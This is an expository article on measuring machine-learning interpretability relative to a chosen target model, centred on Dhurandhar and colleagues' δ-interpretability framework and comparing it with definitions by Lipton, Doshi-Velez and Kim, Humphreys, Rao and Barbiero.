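# Measuring interpretability against a target model: humans, machine-learning models and superhuman systems

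## Why ask to whom a system is interpretable?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which someone can understand what a model does and why. A model here is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Examples include spam filters and programs that estimate a patient's risk of death from their medical record. Some models are small enough to print on a card, such as a short list of if-then rules, or a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A deep neural network has a very large number of weights in many layers, and few of them mean much on their own. It is much easier to run such a network and get an answer than to find out what the answer depends on.

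An explanation of a model is information, beyond the model's outputs, that helps someone see what those outputs depend on. It may be local, covering one decision, such as why an applicant did not get a loan, or global, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. It may be a sentence, an image with the most influential parts highlighted, a similar past case, or a much simpler rule that gives nearly the same answers.

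Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, begin with an example of a global explanation. A neural network had learned to distinguish malware (malicious software) from ordinary code. It did so very well, presumably because its many layers had captured something too complex for people to see. Later it emerged that the main difference lay in the comments, the notes programmers leave for each other in source code. Ordinary code had grammatical comments, while those in malware were missing or badly written. This is unsurprising in hindsight, since people who write malware have little reason to make it readable. The large network, which the paper calls the "complex model", had been reduced to a one-sentence rule. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, the longer version of the paper, add that someone could have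 pieced the rule together from explanations of many single decisions. But they use "interpretability" to mean finding the simple global rule directly, without losing performance.

The source cited for this story, *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools* by Egele, Scholte and colleagues (2012), covers tools that run suspicious programs and record what they do, but it does not describe such a network. Egele and colleagues also point out that analysts generally do not have the source code of malware. Comments exist only in source code, because a compiler drops them when it turns the code into a program that a machine can run. The story is therefore best taken as an illustration, not a documented finding.

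The example still shows that, for the same network and the same rule, whether the rule explains anything depends on who receives it. A programmer who hears the rule can apply it at once, and can see that an attacker could defeat it just by tidying up the comments. The rule is useless to a second detector that reads only compiled programs, because compiled programs contain no comments.

### Definitions that name a human

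Most accounts of interpretability assume that explanations are for a person. This assumption follows from why people want explanations. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces the demand to a mismatch between a model's score on test data and the consequences of using it in the world. One of his examples is a model, reported by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken away the treatment that was keeping them alive. This problem would not show up in a test score, but a doctor who saw how the model handled asthma might well object.

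Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly argue that people need explanations when nobody has written down the whole problem, for instance because a notion of fairness is too abstract to encode, or because no one can list every way a complex system might fail. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because its job is well studied and people already trust the result.

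The meaning of "interpretability" is less settled. Lipton reviewed the literature and found people using the word for several different ideas, which he sorts into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation is useful information that someone draws from a finished model, often without learning how it works. Human decisions can be explained without being transparent. Nobody can inspect the algorithm a doctor's brain used to reach a diagnosis, but the doctor can give reasons for it afterwards.

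Lipton considers a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in "reasonable" time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He grants that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the vagueness within several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude separate one minute from nearly seventeen hours. But it is narrow enough to support his main conclusion that no type of model is interpretable just because of its type. A linear model with a huge number of inputs, or an unwieldy list of rules, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

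Even the same model can count as interpretable or not depending on what the person has to do with it. In a balanced decision tree with 511 yes-or-no questions, each prediction uses only nine of them, so a person can easily follow a single prediction but cannot keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton allows for both versions of the test, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for a prediction.

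Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They took this wording from the dictionary, except for "to a human", which they added. The addition makes the definition about people, which raises a practical problem because claims about what people understand need evidence about people. They complain that much of the field had relied on knowing interpretability when one sees it, and they propose three kinds of evaluation instead.

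*Application-grounded* evaluation tests a system with real users on the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors use it to make diagnoses and check whether the explanations improve the results, for example by helping doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to also compare the system's explanations with ones written by humans, which is a demanding baseline. Such studies give the most direct evidence, but they are slow and expensive.

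*Human-grounded* evaluation still tests people but simplifies the task. Lay people can replace the doctors, which makes the study cheaper and the pool of participants larger. A researcher might show them two explanations and ask which is better, or test which kind they understand best when they have little time.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property as a proxy for explanation quality and optimises it. Sparsity is a common choice. A linear model is sparse if most of its weights are zero, so that only a few inputs affect its output.

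Measuring interpretability by a proxy such as sparsity still depends on people. A computer can easily process a linear model with 500 weights. We prefer one with five because people find it easier to understand, and if they did not, sparsity would only describe the model's size. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, a researcher may show that a method improves the predictions of a model "already proven to be interpretable", or that one model is sparser than another, but both approaches assume that someone has already established interpretability through experiments with people. Dhurandhar and colleagues also read the scheme as always having a human as its final recipient, because the proxies stand in for human complexity.

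There is also no single human standard of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that the explanation a person needs depends on the time available, from a quick decision at a bedside to days of work on a scientific dataset, and on expertise, because experienced people group details into larger units. If they are right, a proxy that researchers have validated on one group of people may not work for another, and anyone who calls a model "interpretable to a human" needs to specify which people they mean and how much time those people have.

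### Simulatability

Among the simplified tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, two have a clear right answer, which makes them easy to score. Both measure simulatability: how well a reader can predict a system's outputs when given an explanation of it. (Lipton uses the same word for his stricter test, in which a person must be able to work through the model's own calculations. A reader who knows the rule about comments might predict the malware detector's verdicts very well and still have no idea what happens inside the network.)

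In *forward simulation*, the reader gets an explanation and an input, and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches what the model does, even where the model is wrong about the world. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a version of *counterfactual simulation* in which the reader sees an explanation, an input and the output, and must work out what to change to get a different output. They also allow for variants. In the one that matters most here, the experimenter changes the input and the reader predicts the new output.

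An explanation can let a reader predict a model's decision in one case but mislead them when the case changes. Suppose a bank's model grants a loan only if the applicant earns at least 40,000 a year and owes less than a third of that income. An applicant earns 35,000 and owes 20,000. The explanation reads "refused because debts are too high", which is true, and someone who has read it will correctly predict a refusal. If the debt were only 5,000, the same reader would probably predict that the loan would be granted. That prediction would be wrong because the income would still be too low, which the explanation didn't mention.

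Forward simulation can miss such gaps. An explanation may reveal the answer, as this one does, and a reader can also do well by guessing. If a model refuses nine applicants in ten, always answering "refused" is right 90% of the time with no explanation. Counterfactual questions make both shortcuts less useful, although guessing can still work if the changes are poorly chosen, for instance if hardly any of them alter the output.

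Doshi-Velez and Kim designed both tasks for people, but the scoring compares a prediction with an output, so it would work the same way if a computer program had made the prediction.

### Opacity relative to an agent

Philosophy of science already had a definition of opacity that depends on who is trying to understand a process. The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed it for computer simulations, which carry out too many steps, too quickly, for any person or group to check them all. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. These elements are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. He also defines a stronger notion, which his 2004 book had not separated from the weaker one. A process is *essentially*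 opaque to X if the nature of X makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

Ordinary opacity can disappear while the agent stays the same. For example, a student who cannot follow a proof today may follow it next month. Study cannot remove essential opacity, which could disappear only for a different kind of agent. Humphreys also notes that agents may disagree about which elements are relevant, since one mathematician may count a step as part of the justification while another considers it too trivial.

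Humphreys wrote "agent" where others would have written "human" because, he argues, machines are now better authorities than people in a growing number of sciences. People therefore face what he calls the anthropocentric predicament, in which they must understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which people still deal with science that machines partly carry out, from a fully automated one. One can set human cognitive abilities aside altogether only in the automated scenario. Humphreys finds that scenario more interesting but confines himself to the hybrid one, which he expected to last for the near term. Lipton's definition and Doshi-Velez and Kim's also belong to the hybrid scenario.

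Humphreys's definition is not yet a measure of interpretability, because it gives no credit for partial knowledge. A process is opaque to an agent who lacks even one relevant element of it. The programmer who has learned the rule about comments has gained real knowledge, but by this definition the network is as opaque to her as before. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This would help account for partial knowledge of the steps, but would help less with a rule that describes none of them.

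Alvarado (2021) raises a more basic objection in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, arguing that some opacity, in machine learning as well as in simulations, does not arise from any limitation of the agent. If so, replacing a human reader with a more capable one would not always help, and some processes may be opaque to every reader. The objection applies more to Humphreys's account of where opacity comes from than to the form of his definition, which allows a process to be opaque relative to every agent X.

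In 2017, Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed defining interpretability relative to a chosen recipient, the target model (TM), which may be a person, another machine-learning model or an entity with superhuman abilities. A procedure is any method that carries information to the target model, and it is interpretable to the extent that this information improves the target model's performance on its task.

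## How does the general definition work?

Measuring interpretability against a target model has a precedent in the theory of computation, where computer scientists classify a language (a set of strings of symbols) by the kind of machine needed to recognise it. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise any regular language, while some context-free languages require a machine with an unlimited stack. Dhurandhar and colleagues wanted to classify explanations similarly, by what is needed to use them.

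### The condition

An observer (whoever judges interpretability) first chooses a target model M and a task. M belongs to a hypothesis class H, the set of functions it can represent. If M is a linear model, for example, H might contain every linear function of the available inputs. The observer also chooses a target distribution, which describes the cases where performance matters, and a loss function, which scores each error. The expected error e(M) is M's average loss over the target distribution.

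A procedure then communicates information I to the target model, which results in an updated model M(I). The procedure is δ-interpretable if M(I) still belongs to H and

e(M(I)) ≤ δ · e(M).

δ caps the error afterwards as a fraction of the error before, so lower is better. Suppose the programmer who heard the rule about comments used to misjudge 30 programs in 100 and now misjudges 6. For her, the rule has a δ of 6/30, or 0.2. The rule changes nothing for the detector that reads only compiled programs, so δ is 1.

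If M(I) could lie outside H, someone could replace a linear model with a neural network and count the improvement as an explanation. Requiring M(I) to stay in H also limits which information is useful. A linear model can use information about its weights or which inputs to include, but not about how two inputs interact. Suppose patients with both diabetes and heart failure cost an insurer more than the separate costs of the two diseases added together. A linear model with one input per disease cannot represent this, so the discovery does not count as an explanation for that model, however useful it would be to a doctor.

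The target distribution determines whether an explanation is global or local. The observer can count all cases equally for a global explanation, or give more weight to one region for a local one. For example, a bank that wants to explain refusals just below its income limit would measure the error mostly on applicants with incomes near that limit.

Dhurandhar and colleagues include performance in the definition because, they argue, people who ask for an interpretation expect it to bear on the task. Without a requirement like this, any statement could count as an explanation of anything.

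A 0.8-interpretable procedure is also 0.9-interpretable, because an error that is at most 80% of the old one is also at most 90% of it. The informative value is the smallest δ that works, which is the new error divided by the old error. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the result as a partial ordering of procedures, relative to a target model and a target distribution. Once these and the loss function are fixed, the ratios rank any two procedures. Comparisons across tasks mean much less, because cutting an error from 40% to 20% and cutting one from 2% to 1% both give a δ of 0.5.

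They also suggest some extensions. If there are several target distributions, the observer can report the worst δ. If small differences don't matter in practice, the observer can set a tolerance α and treat two procedures as equivalent when their δ values differ by no more than α. The resulting groups are not strict equivalence classes, because with an α of 0.05, 0.80 ties with 0.85 and 0.85 ties with 0.90, but 0.80 does not tie with 0.90. An explanation may also help a target model reach the same accuracy from fewer training examples, but δ stays at 1, so someone would have to measure this benefit separately.

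Under the general definition, the information can come from any source, even an oracle that produces useful facts, so no complex model is required. Taken literally, this means that giving the target model more labelled examples is also an interpretable procedure, provided that the model's error falls.

In the special case, the information comes from a complex model C. C is δ-interpretable relative to M if some procedure derives information from C, communicates it to M and meets the same condition. The procedure may examine C's inner workings or only observe its inputs and outputs. One successful procedure is enough to show that C is δ-interpretable, but a failed one does not rule it out, because another procedure might succeed. A δ measured with one procedure is therefore an upper limit on the best δ for C.

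A figure caption in the original paper describes δ as the minimum fraction by which performance improves, which would make higher values better, but under the formal definition lower values are better. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) uses the term in an unrelated sense, calling system B δ-interpretable by system A on an input if the distance between their outputs is less than δ. This measures how closely the two systems agree rather than a change in performance.

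### Teacher, student and parent

The 2018 revision of the paper compares the complex model to a teacher, the target model to a student, and the observer to a parent. The parent does not need to follow the lessons or know the subject, only to compare the student's results before and after the lessons.

δ compares the student's error rate after the lessons with the same student's error rate before them, not with the teacher's. A student whose error rate drops from 40% to 20% has a δ of 0.5, whether the teacher gets 1% of the answers wrong or 15%. A different student might learn much less from the same lessons.

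A lesson can also make the student's results worse. If the error rate rises from 20% to 25%, δ is 1.25. The student did take in the lesson, in the sense that the new beliefs are still ones this student can hold, but they led to more mistakes. A procedure with a δ above 1 is therefore interpretable but bad, whereas a lesson in a language the student doesn't speak has no effect at all. Calling a procedure "δ-interpretable" conveys very little without the value of δ, since almost any procedure whose information fits into H meets the condition for some δ.

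Dhurandhar and colleagues apply the definition to defensive distillation, which trains a neural network on another network's output probabilities to make it harder to fool with tiny changes to an image. In published results on handwritten digits, the trained network's error on ordinary images rose by 27%, which gives a δ of 1.27. Errors on that task are rare, so the absolute increase is small. An increase from 1.00% to 1.27%, for example, would give the same δ.

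### Teaching through confidence

Most of the examples in the 2017 paper are procedures that other researchers invented. The longer version adds new procedures, which use the complex model's confidence to weight the training data.

Suppose there are two classes, and the complex model gives one training case a 0.95 probability of being in the first class and another a 0.6 probability. Both cases get the same one-bit label, so a target model that learns from labels alone treats them alike. The complex model's confidence also shows how clear-cut each case is.

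The experimenter trains the complex model, records its confidence on each of the target model's training cases, and then retrains the target model with each case's loss multiplied by a weight. The retrained model is still of the same type, so it stays in H. In the classroom analogy, the teacher tells the student which exercises to concentrate on and which to skip.

In one version, the weight is the distance between the complex model's confidence and one half. This assumes that the complex model is accurate enough for its probabilities to stand in for the true ones. In the case with a probability of 0.95, a target model that agrees with the complex model will be wrong 5% of the time, and one that disagrees will be wrong 95% of the time, so disagreement adds 0.90 to the expected error. In the case with a probability of 0.6, the figures are 40% and 60%, so disagreement adds only 0.20. In general,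 if the complex model's preferred class has probability p, disagreeing adds 2(p − ½). The rest of the expected error is the same whatever the target model does, so minimising the total means weighting each disagreement by p − ½. The first case therefore counts 4.5 times as much as the second.

Another version suits target models that produce probabilities. It fits their probabilities to those of the complex model and adds a term that rewards a clear margin between the two classes. Apart from that term, it closely resembles ordinary distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's probabilities.

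Both versions depend on the starting assumption. If the complex model is confidently wrong about some cases, the weights will push the target model towards the same mistakes. If it is almost certain about every case, the weights are nearly equal and convey very little information to the target model.

The longer paper tests the two versions on data about smells. The dataset covers hundreds of molecules, each with thousands of measured chemical features and ratings averaged over almost 50 people. The task was to predict whether a molecule's pleasantness was above or below 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. The complex model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its test error was 0.24. The target model was a lasso, a linear model whose training pushes many weights to zero, and its initial error was 0.32. Fitting the probabilities reduced this to 0.26, for a δ of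 0.26/0.32, or 0.81. Weighting by the distance from one half instead reduced it to 0.27, for a δ of 0.84.

By this measure, fitting the probabilities was the better procedure, though the two procedures would tie with a tolerance of 0.05. Fitting the probabilities closed three quarters of the gap between the lasso and the random forest, which δ alone does not show.

The researchers also showed the improved lasso's most important features to experts, who recognised them as describing the molecules' shape and how charge moves within them. The experts used this to plan new laboratory experiments. This is some evidence that people could use the result too, but the δ of 0.81 measures only the lasso's improvement.

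### Robustness and the second number

A target model may do better on a test set and still fail when the cases change slightly. To capture this, Dhurandhar and colleagues add a second number, γ. The observer takes a sample S of ordinary cases from the target distribution and a sample R of altered ones, for instance images with small disturbances. Let ê stand for the error measured on a sample. A procedure is (δ, γ)-interpretable if M(I) belongs to H and meets two conditions:

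ê(M(I), S) ≤ δ · ê(M, S)

ê(M(I), R) − ê(M(I), S) ≤ γ · [ê(M, R) − ê(M, S)]

The upper line is the old condition, with samples in place of the full distribution. The lower line requires the gap between the error on altered cases and the error on ordinary cases to be, after the information arrives, at most γ times what it was before. If γ is below 1, the alterations add less error than they did before.

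Together, the two numbers limit the new error on altered cases to δ times the old error on ordinary cases plus γ times the old gap. If neither number exceeds 1, and the original model did no better on altered cases than on ordinary ones, the error on altered cases cannot have gone up.

The longer version works through an example with artificial data, in which two classes of points lie on either side of a curve and some labels are wrong. The target model is linear and can only draw a straight line between the classes, so it is bound to make mistakes. The complex model is a nearest-neighbours classifier, which predicts each point's class from the closest training points, and its accuracy is 0.856. Fitting the linear model to the complex model's probabilities, with the margin term, raised the linear model's accuracy from 0.766 to 0.782. For the robustness test, the researchers flipped 10% of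 the labels. The original linear model's accuracy fell to 0.71, and the improved model's fell to 0.722.

δ is a ratio of errors, where error is one minus accuracy. The error fell from 0.234 to 0.218, so δ is 0.218/0.234, or about 0.9316, which the paper gives as 0.931. The gap was 0.766 − 0.71 = 0.056 before and 0.782 − 0.722 = 0.060 after, so γ is 0.060/0.056, or 1.071. The procedure is therefore (0.931, 1.071)-interpretable.

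The improved model still did better than the original on the altered data, even though a γ above 1 looks like a loss of robustness. The gap is wider mostly because of how the test works. If a share p of the labels is flipped at random, then on average the same share of a classifier's right answers become wrong and of its wrong answers become right, so a classifier with accuracy a loses p(2a − 1). With 10% of labels flipped, the drop is 0.053 for the original model and 0.056 for the improved one, which already makes γ about 1.06. In a test of this kind, any gain in accuracy pushes γ above 1, even if the model has become no more fragile.

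A γ of 0 can mislead in the opposite direction, because it looks like a perfect score but may only mean that robustness wasn't tested. When there was no robustness test, Dhurandhar and colleagues treat the altered cases as coming from the target distribution itself. Both gaps are then zero on average, so the condition holds for every γ, and they enter 0.

The same cancellation occurs if the observer knows the true errors over the whole target distribution and also uses that distribution for the altered cases. The robustness condition then becomes 0 ≤ 0, and only δ remains. Dhurandhar and colleagues conclude that robustness is an issue only because test sets are incomplete. This is right if average error is all that matters, but the average can be very low even when the target model nearly always fails on some rare kind of case, which matters to a doctor treating such a patient.

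### The range of target models

The same ratio applies to target models that have very little else in common.

| Target model | Information | Error before | Error after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of health costs | 19 additional diagnosis inputs | 103.64% | 95.83% | 0.925 |
| Factory engineer | A list of at most four rules | 20% | 19% | 0.95 |
| Students | Decision lists | 50% | 18% | 0.36 |
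| Students | Decision sets | 50% | 3% | 0.06 |
| Lasso model of odours | A random forest's probabilities | 32% | 26% | 0.81 |

The health-cost figures come from Chang and Weiner (2010), *An in-depth assessment of a diagnosis-based risk adjustment model*, which examined how well people's diagnoses account for what they cost Taiwan's national health insurance. Its prospective analysis used diagnoses from 2002 and spending from 2003 for 164,562 people. Because the diagnostic coding system had about 15,000 codes, the study grouped them into 264 clusters for the complex model and 32 broad groups for the linear model. A stepwise procedure selected 19 of the 264 clusters based on statistical significance and how widely they applied to different types of spending. Adding these 19 inputs to the linear model reduced its error from 103.64% to 95.83%, which is 0.925 times its original value.

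Whether the updated model is still in H depends on how the observer defines H. If H contains only linear models of the 32 broad groups, a model that uses the 19 new inputs is not in H, and the procedure doesn't qualify. Dhurandhar and colleagues allow a procedure to change which inputs a linear model uses, so their H must include more than those models.

The updated linear model also did slightly better than the complex model, whose error was 96.52%. With a δ of 0.925, the improvement looks modest.

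Whether a procedure counts as interpretable also depends heavily on the error measure, or loss function. The percentages here give the average size of a miss relative to average spending, so predicting that every patient would cost nothing scores exactly 100%. The original linear model did worse than that. Because a linear model with all its weights set to zero is still a linear model, predicting zero for everyone would count as a 0.965-interpretable procedure, even though it would be useless to an insurer. A measure that penalizes large misses more heavily would probably rule it out.

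The factory engineer is the only human in the 2017 paper's table. He worked in semiconductor manufacturing, where each wafer, a slice of material that holds a group of chips, came with thousands of measurements such as temperatures, pressures and gas flows. Dhurandhar and colleagues built a list of at most four rules from data on 8,926 wafers and showed it to him. He found a problem with some of the gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the share outside it fell from 20% to 19%, a ratio of 0.95.

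A single percentage point can be worth a lot of money in that industry, but the rise in yield is weak evidence about the rule list. It comes from one engineer and one before-and-after comparison, and the paper reports no similar production line without the rules that could show whether the yield would have risen anyway. The yield also measures the factory's output, which depends on more than the engineer's knowledge. He may have learned far more than a δ of 0.95 suggests, or he may have already suspected the gas flows.

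The 2018 revision includes a study with 47 students, in which the effect is much larger. Their accuracy went from 50% to 97% with decision sets and to 82% with decision lists. Both formats consist of if-then rules. Each rule in a decision list applies only if all the earlier ones did not, so a reader has to keep track of what has been ruled out, whereas the rules in a decision set can be read separately. Error fell from 50% to 3% with decision sets and to 18% with decision lists, which gives δ values of 0.06 and 0.36, a sixfold difference. However, 50% is also what people would score by guessing on yes-or-no questions. If the 50% baseline reflects guessing, δ measures how far the students got from chance, not how much they improved on what they already knew.

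Other entries in the 2017 table have a similar problem. LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model around it, gets a δ of 0.1 on book reviews because it missed far fewer of the important features than a random selection did. MMD-critic, which picks out typical examples from a dataset, gets 0.24 when compared with 200 random examples. In both cases, "before" means that the target model was given random information. An observer can make almost any procedure look good by choosing a bad enough starting point, so a δ is hard to interpret unless the observer also reports what information the target model started with.

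For tasks with no right answers to compare with, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using whatever measure people already use, such as a score for how well a program has grouped similar items, or the total reward for a program that learns by trial and error. For people who don't intend to act on an explanation, they propose measuring satisfaction, or confidence in the complex model. This makes the definition very broad and weakens the link to performance that was supposed to keep explanations relevant. A persuasive explanation of a bad model would get a good δ because it would increase people's confidence in the model.

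### What changed between 2017 and 2018

Both versions set the same condition on the error but describe the target model differently. The 2017 workshop paper allows the target model to be "even an entity with superhuman capabilities" and adds that it does not have to be interpretable, because it serves only as a benchmark for whether the information is relevant. A deep neural network can therefore be a target model, as in the example of defensive distillation.

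The 2018 revision describes the target model as coming from a simpler complexity class. This fits its experiments, where a lasso learns from a random forest and small networks learn from large ones. It does not fit a superhuman reader, who would normally be more capable than the system under study, or defensive distillation, where the two networks are the same size. However, the formula does not compare H with the complex model's own class, so a superhuman reader can meet the condition in either version. The revision's abstract also still says that the target model may or may not be a human.

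The revision also distinguishes the framework from machine teaching, where the goal is to find the smallest set of examples from which a student can learn a particular concept. The framework has no fixed concept to teach and does not require the information to be short, though the revision acknowledges that brevity may matter for some target models, such as people.

The paper's closing discussion proposes a way to predict when teaching will work. The method would compare how many extra bits of information per training example the target model needs to improve by a given amount with how many the complex model can supply. If the supply exceeds the need, the improvement may be possible. The researchers left this idea for future work, so for now the only way to find a procedure's δ is to try it on the target model.

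Both versions return to human readers at the end. They cite research on how many pieces of information a person can hold in mind and on what makes a concept hard to learn. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they note that expertise may matter. They suggest using such findings to build target models that approximate people, which would again require some measure of human cognitive complexity.

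## Can a definition of interpretability do without a measure of human complexity?

The definition of δ involves a target model, a hypothesis class, a target distribution and a loss function, but it doesn't specify how many rules a person can remember or how many weights they can take in. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider this an advantage. They began by asking whether interpretability is sparsity, entropy or something more general, and whether the limits of human memory should affect the answer. Because human complexity may be hard to characterise, they left the choice of target model open. Four of the five target models in their 2017 table are machines, which let them try out the definition "without the need to pin down human complexity". Anyone who later learns more about people can use a person as the target model without changing the formula.

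Formal languages show why this is a reasonable way to build a definition. Take strings of the letters a and b. To check whether a string has an even number of a's, a machine only has to store whether the count so far is odd or even, so a fixed memory is enough for strings of any length. To check whether a string consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, the machine has to count the a's, and a long enough string will overflow any fixed memory. A machine with an unlimited stack can do it by adding a token for every a and removing one for every b. The second language is therefore harder in a precise sense, and computer scientists could prove this without studying how people read strings.

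People fit this scheme less neatly than machines do. Computer scientists can prove what each machine cannot do because they specify it completely, and nobody can specify a person that way. The machines can also be ordered by power, since a machine with a stack can recognise every language that a machine without one can. Nobody has shown that people and linear models can be ordered this way.

### Candidate measures of human complexity

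Dhurandhar and colleagues end the 2017 paper with three findings about people that researchers could use to build more human-like target models.

The best-known limit on human cognition is that people can hold about seven pieces of information in short-term memory. One proposal, which cites Lisman and Idiart (1995) for this limit, is to choose target models that make simple use of no more than seven pieces. A linear model with seven non-zero weights might qualify, as might a list of seven short rules. But the limit applies to what a person holds in mind at once, so someone with the rules on paper may be able to use a much longer list.

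The second finding, reported by Jacob Feldman in 2000, is that the difficulty people have learning a concept is proportional to its Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest logical formula equivalent to it. Suppose a bank lends to people who own a house and have a job, and also to people who own a house and have no job. The rule mentions four conditions but reduces to "owns a house", which has a length of one. "Owns a house and has a job" has a length of two. "Owns a house or has a job, but not both" has a length of four, because the shortest version using only "and", "or" and "not" is "house and no job, or job and no house". The last two rules involve the same two facts, so a count of items in memory treats them alike, but the final rule is twice as hard by Feldman's measure.

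The third measure, Rademacher complexity, comes from learning theory and captures how well a learner can fit random labels. To estimate it for a person, an experimenter can label n items +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, let the person study them, and then ask the person to recall the labels. The score for each labelling is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by n, and the estimate is the average score over many random labellings. Someone who gets 16 of 20 labels right scores (16 − 4)/20, or 0.6, on that labelling. A learner who can fit any labels scores 1, and their success in fitting real labels is no evidence that they have found a pattern.

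In 2009, Zhu, Gibson and Rogers derived bounds on this quantity for people. The bounds depend on the complexity of the domain and the number of items, so a person has no single value. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe the bounds as loose but say they follow the trend in experiments with words and images. Experimenters get this measure by testing people, so it requires no theory of memory.

Dhurandhar and colleagues expect experts to take in more detail and suggest raising the limits for experienced readers, but they do not say by how much. A dozen odd pressure readings might be a dozen separate items to a newcomer at a chip factory but one familiar fault to an engineer. We can therefore tell little from a limit of seven items about how long an explanation can be until we know what counts as one item for that reader.

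The form of an explanation matters as well as its length. In the study of 47 students, which Dhurandhar and colleagues take from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the rules linked symptoms to diseases, and the students did much better with decision sets than with decision lists. Feldman's measure may explain why. If the third rule in a decision set applies when a patient has a fever, its condition has a length of one. In a decision list, the same rule applies only if the patient has a fever and neither of the first two rules fits, so its condition has a length of at least three. This may not be the whole explanation, because the two formats came from different learning methods and the rules may have differed.

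### An algorithmic limit

Some theories of interpretability include a limit on the reader. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation of a model f as a function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. Rao counts a function as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, is at most some threshold k. In the terms of Dhurandhar and colleagues, the functions within this threshold form a hypothesis class, and k is the only description of the reader.

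Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same complexity. The theorem compares the explanation's complexity with the model's and doesn't require a limit on the complexity humans can understand.

The human limit becomes necessary when Rao turns to regulation. The main result there is a trilemma in which no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations, and negligible explanation error. The proof assumes a human threshold, k_human, and a model whose complexity exceeds it. Rao never gives k_human a value. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable in general, so no general method can determine which side of the threshold a model is on.

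The trilemma also requires more than one wrong answer, since one error in a billion cases may well be negligible. Rao argues that the error stops being negligible as the gap between K(f) and k_human grows. But the proof's lower bound is the smallest distance between any correct output and a different output, and neither K(f) nor k_human appears in it. For a yes-or-no model scored on its worst case, the bound is 1 whether the gap is a hundred bits or a hundred million. If the outputs are real numbers, a wrong output can be arbitrarily close to the right one, so the bound is zero. The proof therefore does not establish the trilemma, though it may still hold for many models.

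Rao has a stronger result for functions with no pattern. Suppose a model takes n yes-or-no inputs and its answer in each of the 2ⁿ possible cases is random. According to Rao, any explanation shorter than almost 2ⁿ bits will nearly always be wrong in at least a quarter of the cases. That bound is too high, because an explanation that lists the answers for three quarters of the cases and fills in the rest at random would be wrong in only about an eighth. The counting argument in the proof works for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits, which is more than 190 million bits for 30 inputs. Nobody could absorb an explanation that long, so the conclusion holds for human readers even though k_human is unknown.

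Some claims about people thus need only a rough ceiling on human complexity. But trained models are not random functions. If a model has a lot of structure, an accurate explanation of it might be just short enough for a person or slightly too long, and then the exact threshold would matter.

Program length is also a doubtful scale. Rao says Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function. A short program can compute any digit of π, yet nobody can work out the billionth digit in their head. Most people recognise a friend's face easily, though a program that did the same would be long. Rao's questions for future research include how to find complexity measures that better match human cognition.

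### A bounded user

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) also starts without specifying who or what interprets the model. The "target entity" can be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI. Unlike Dhurandhar and colleagues, Barbiero and colleagues require premises about what this entity can interpret before they can say anything about a model. They compare these premises to Euclid's postulates, because changing them produces a different but consistent theory.

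Their own theory uses a "bounded formal user" with a vocabulary of concepts, a way of scoring how far each concept applies, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three requirements. First, its concepts must change in the same direction as the user's, so if the user thinks an apple has become bigger, the model's measure of size must also increase. Second, its output must depend only on those concepts. Third, it must combine them in a way that the user can tractably reason about. They say a rule with a thousand conditions would fail the last requirement because no human could meaningfully process it.

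Barbiero and colleagues turn the last requirement into mathematics by describing what leaves an acceptable function unchanged. If the user can reason about linear functions, for example, then the value at any point c must equal the average of the values at equal distances on either side:

f(c) = ½ [f(c + s) + f(c − s)]

This holds for every linear function and fails for f(c) = c², where the average is too high by s². But the test depends only on the shape of the function, so a linear function of a thousand concepts passes it just as a linear function of two does.

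This matters in their experiments, where they trained small language models that predict the next word from 623 concepts. They count the third requirement as met because the final step is linear. They also examine Steerling-8B, a larger language model with about 33,000 labelled concepts, and find that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them. They write that even 500 are difficult for a human to inspect, and by that standard 623 are too many for a human user. The theory can also express sparsity by requiring the output to ignore certain concepts, but someone would still have to decide how many concepts a person can handle. When the researchers restricted Steerling-8B to 16 concepts at a time, its predictions got worse.

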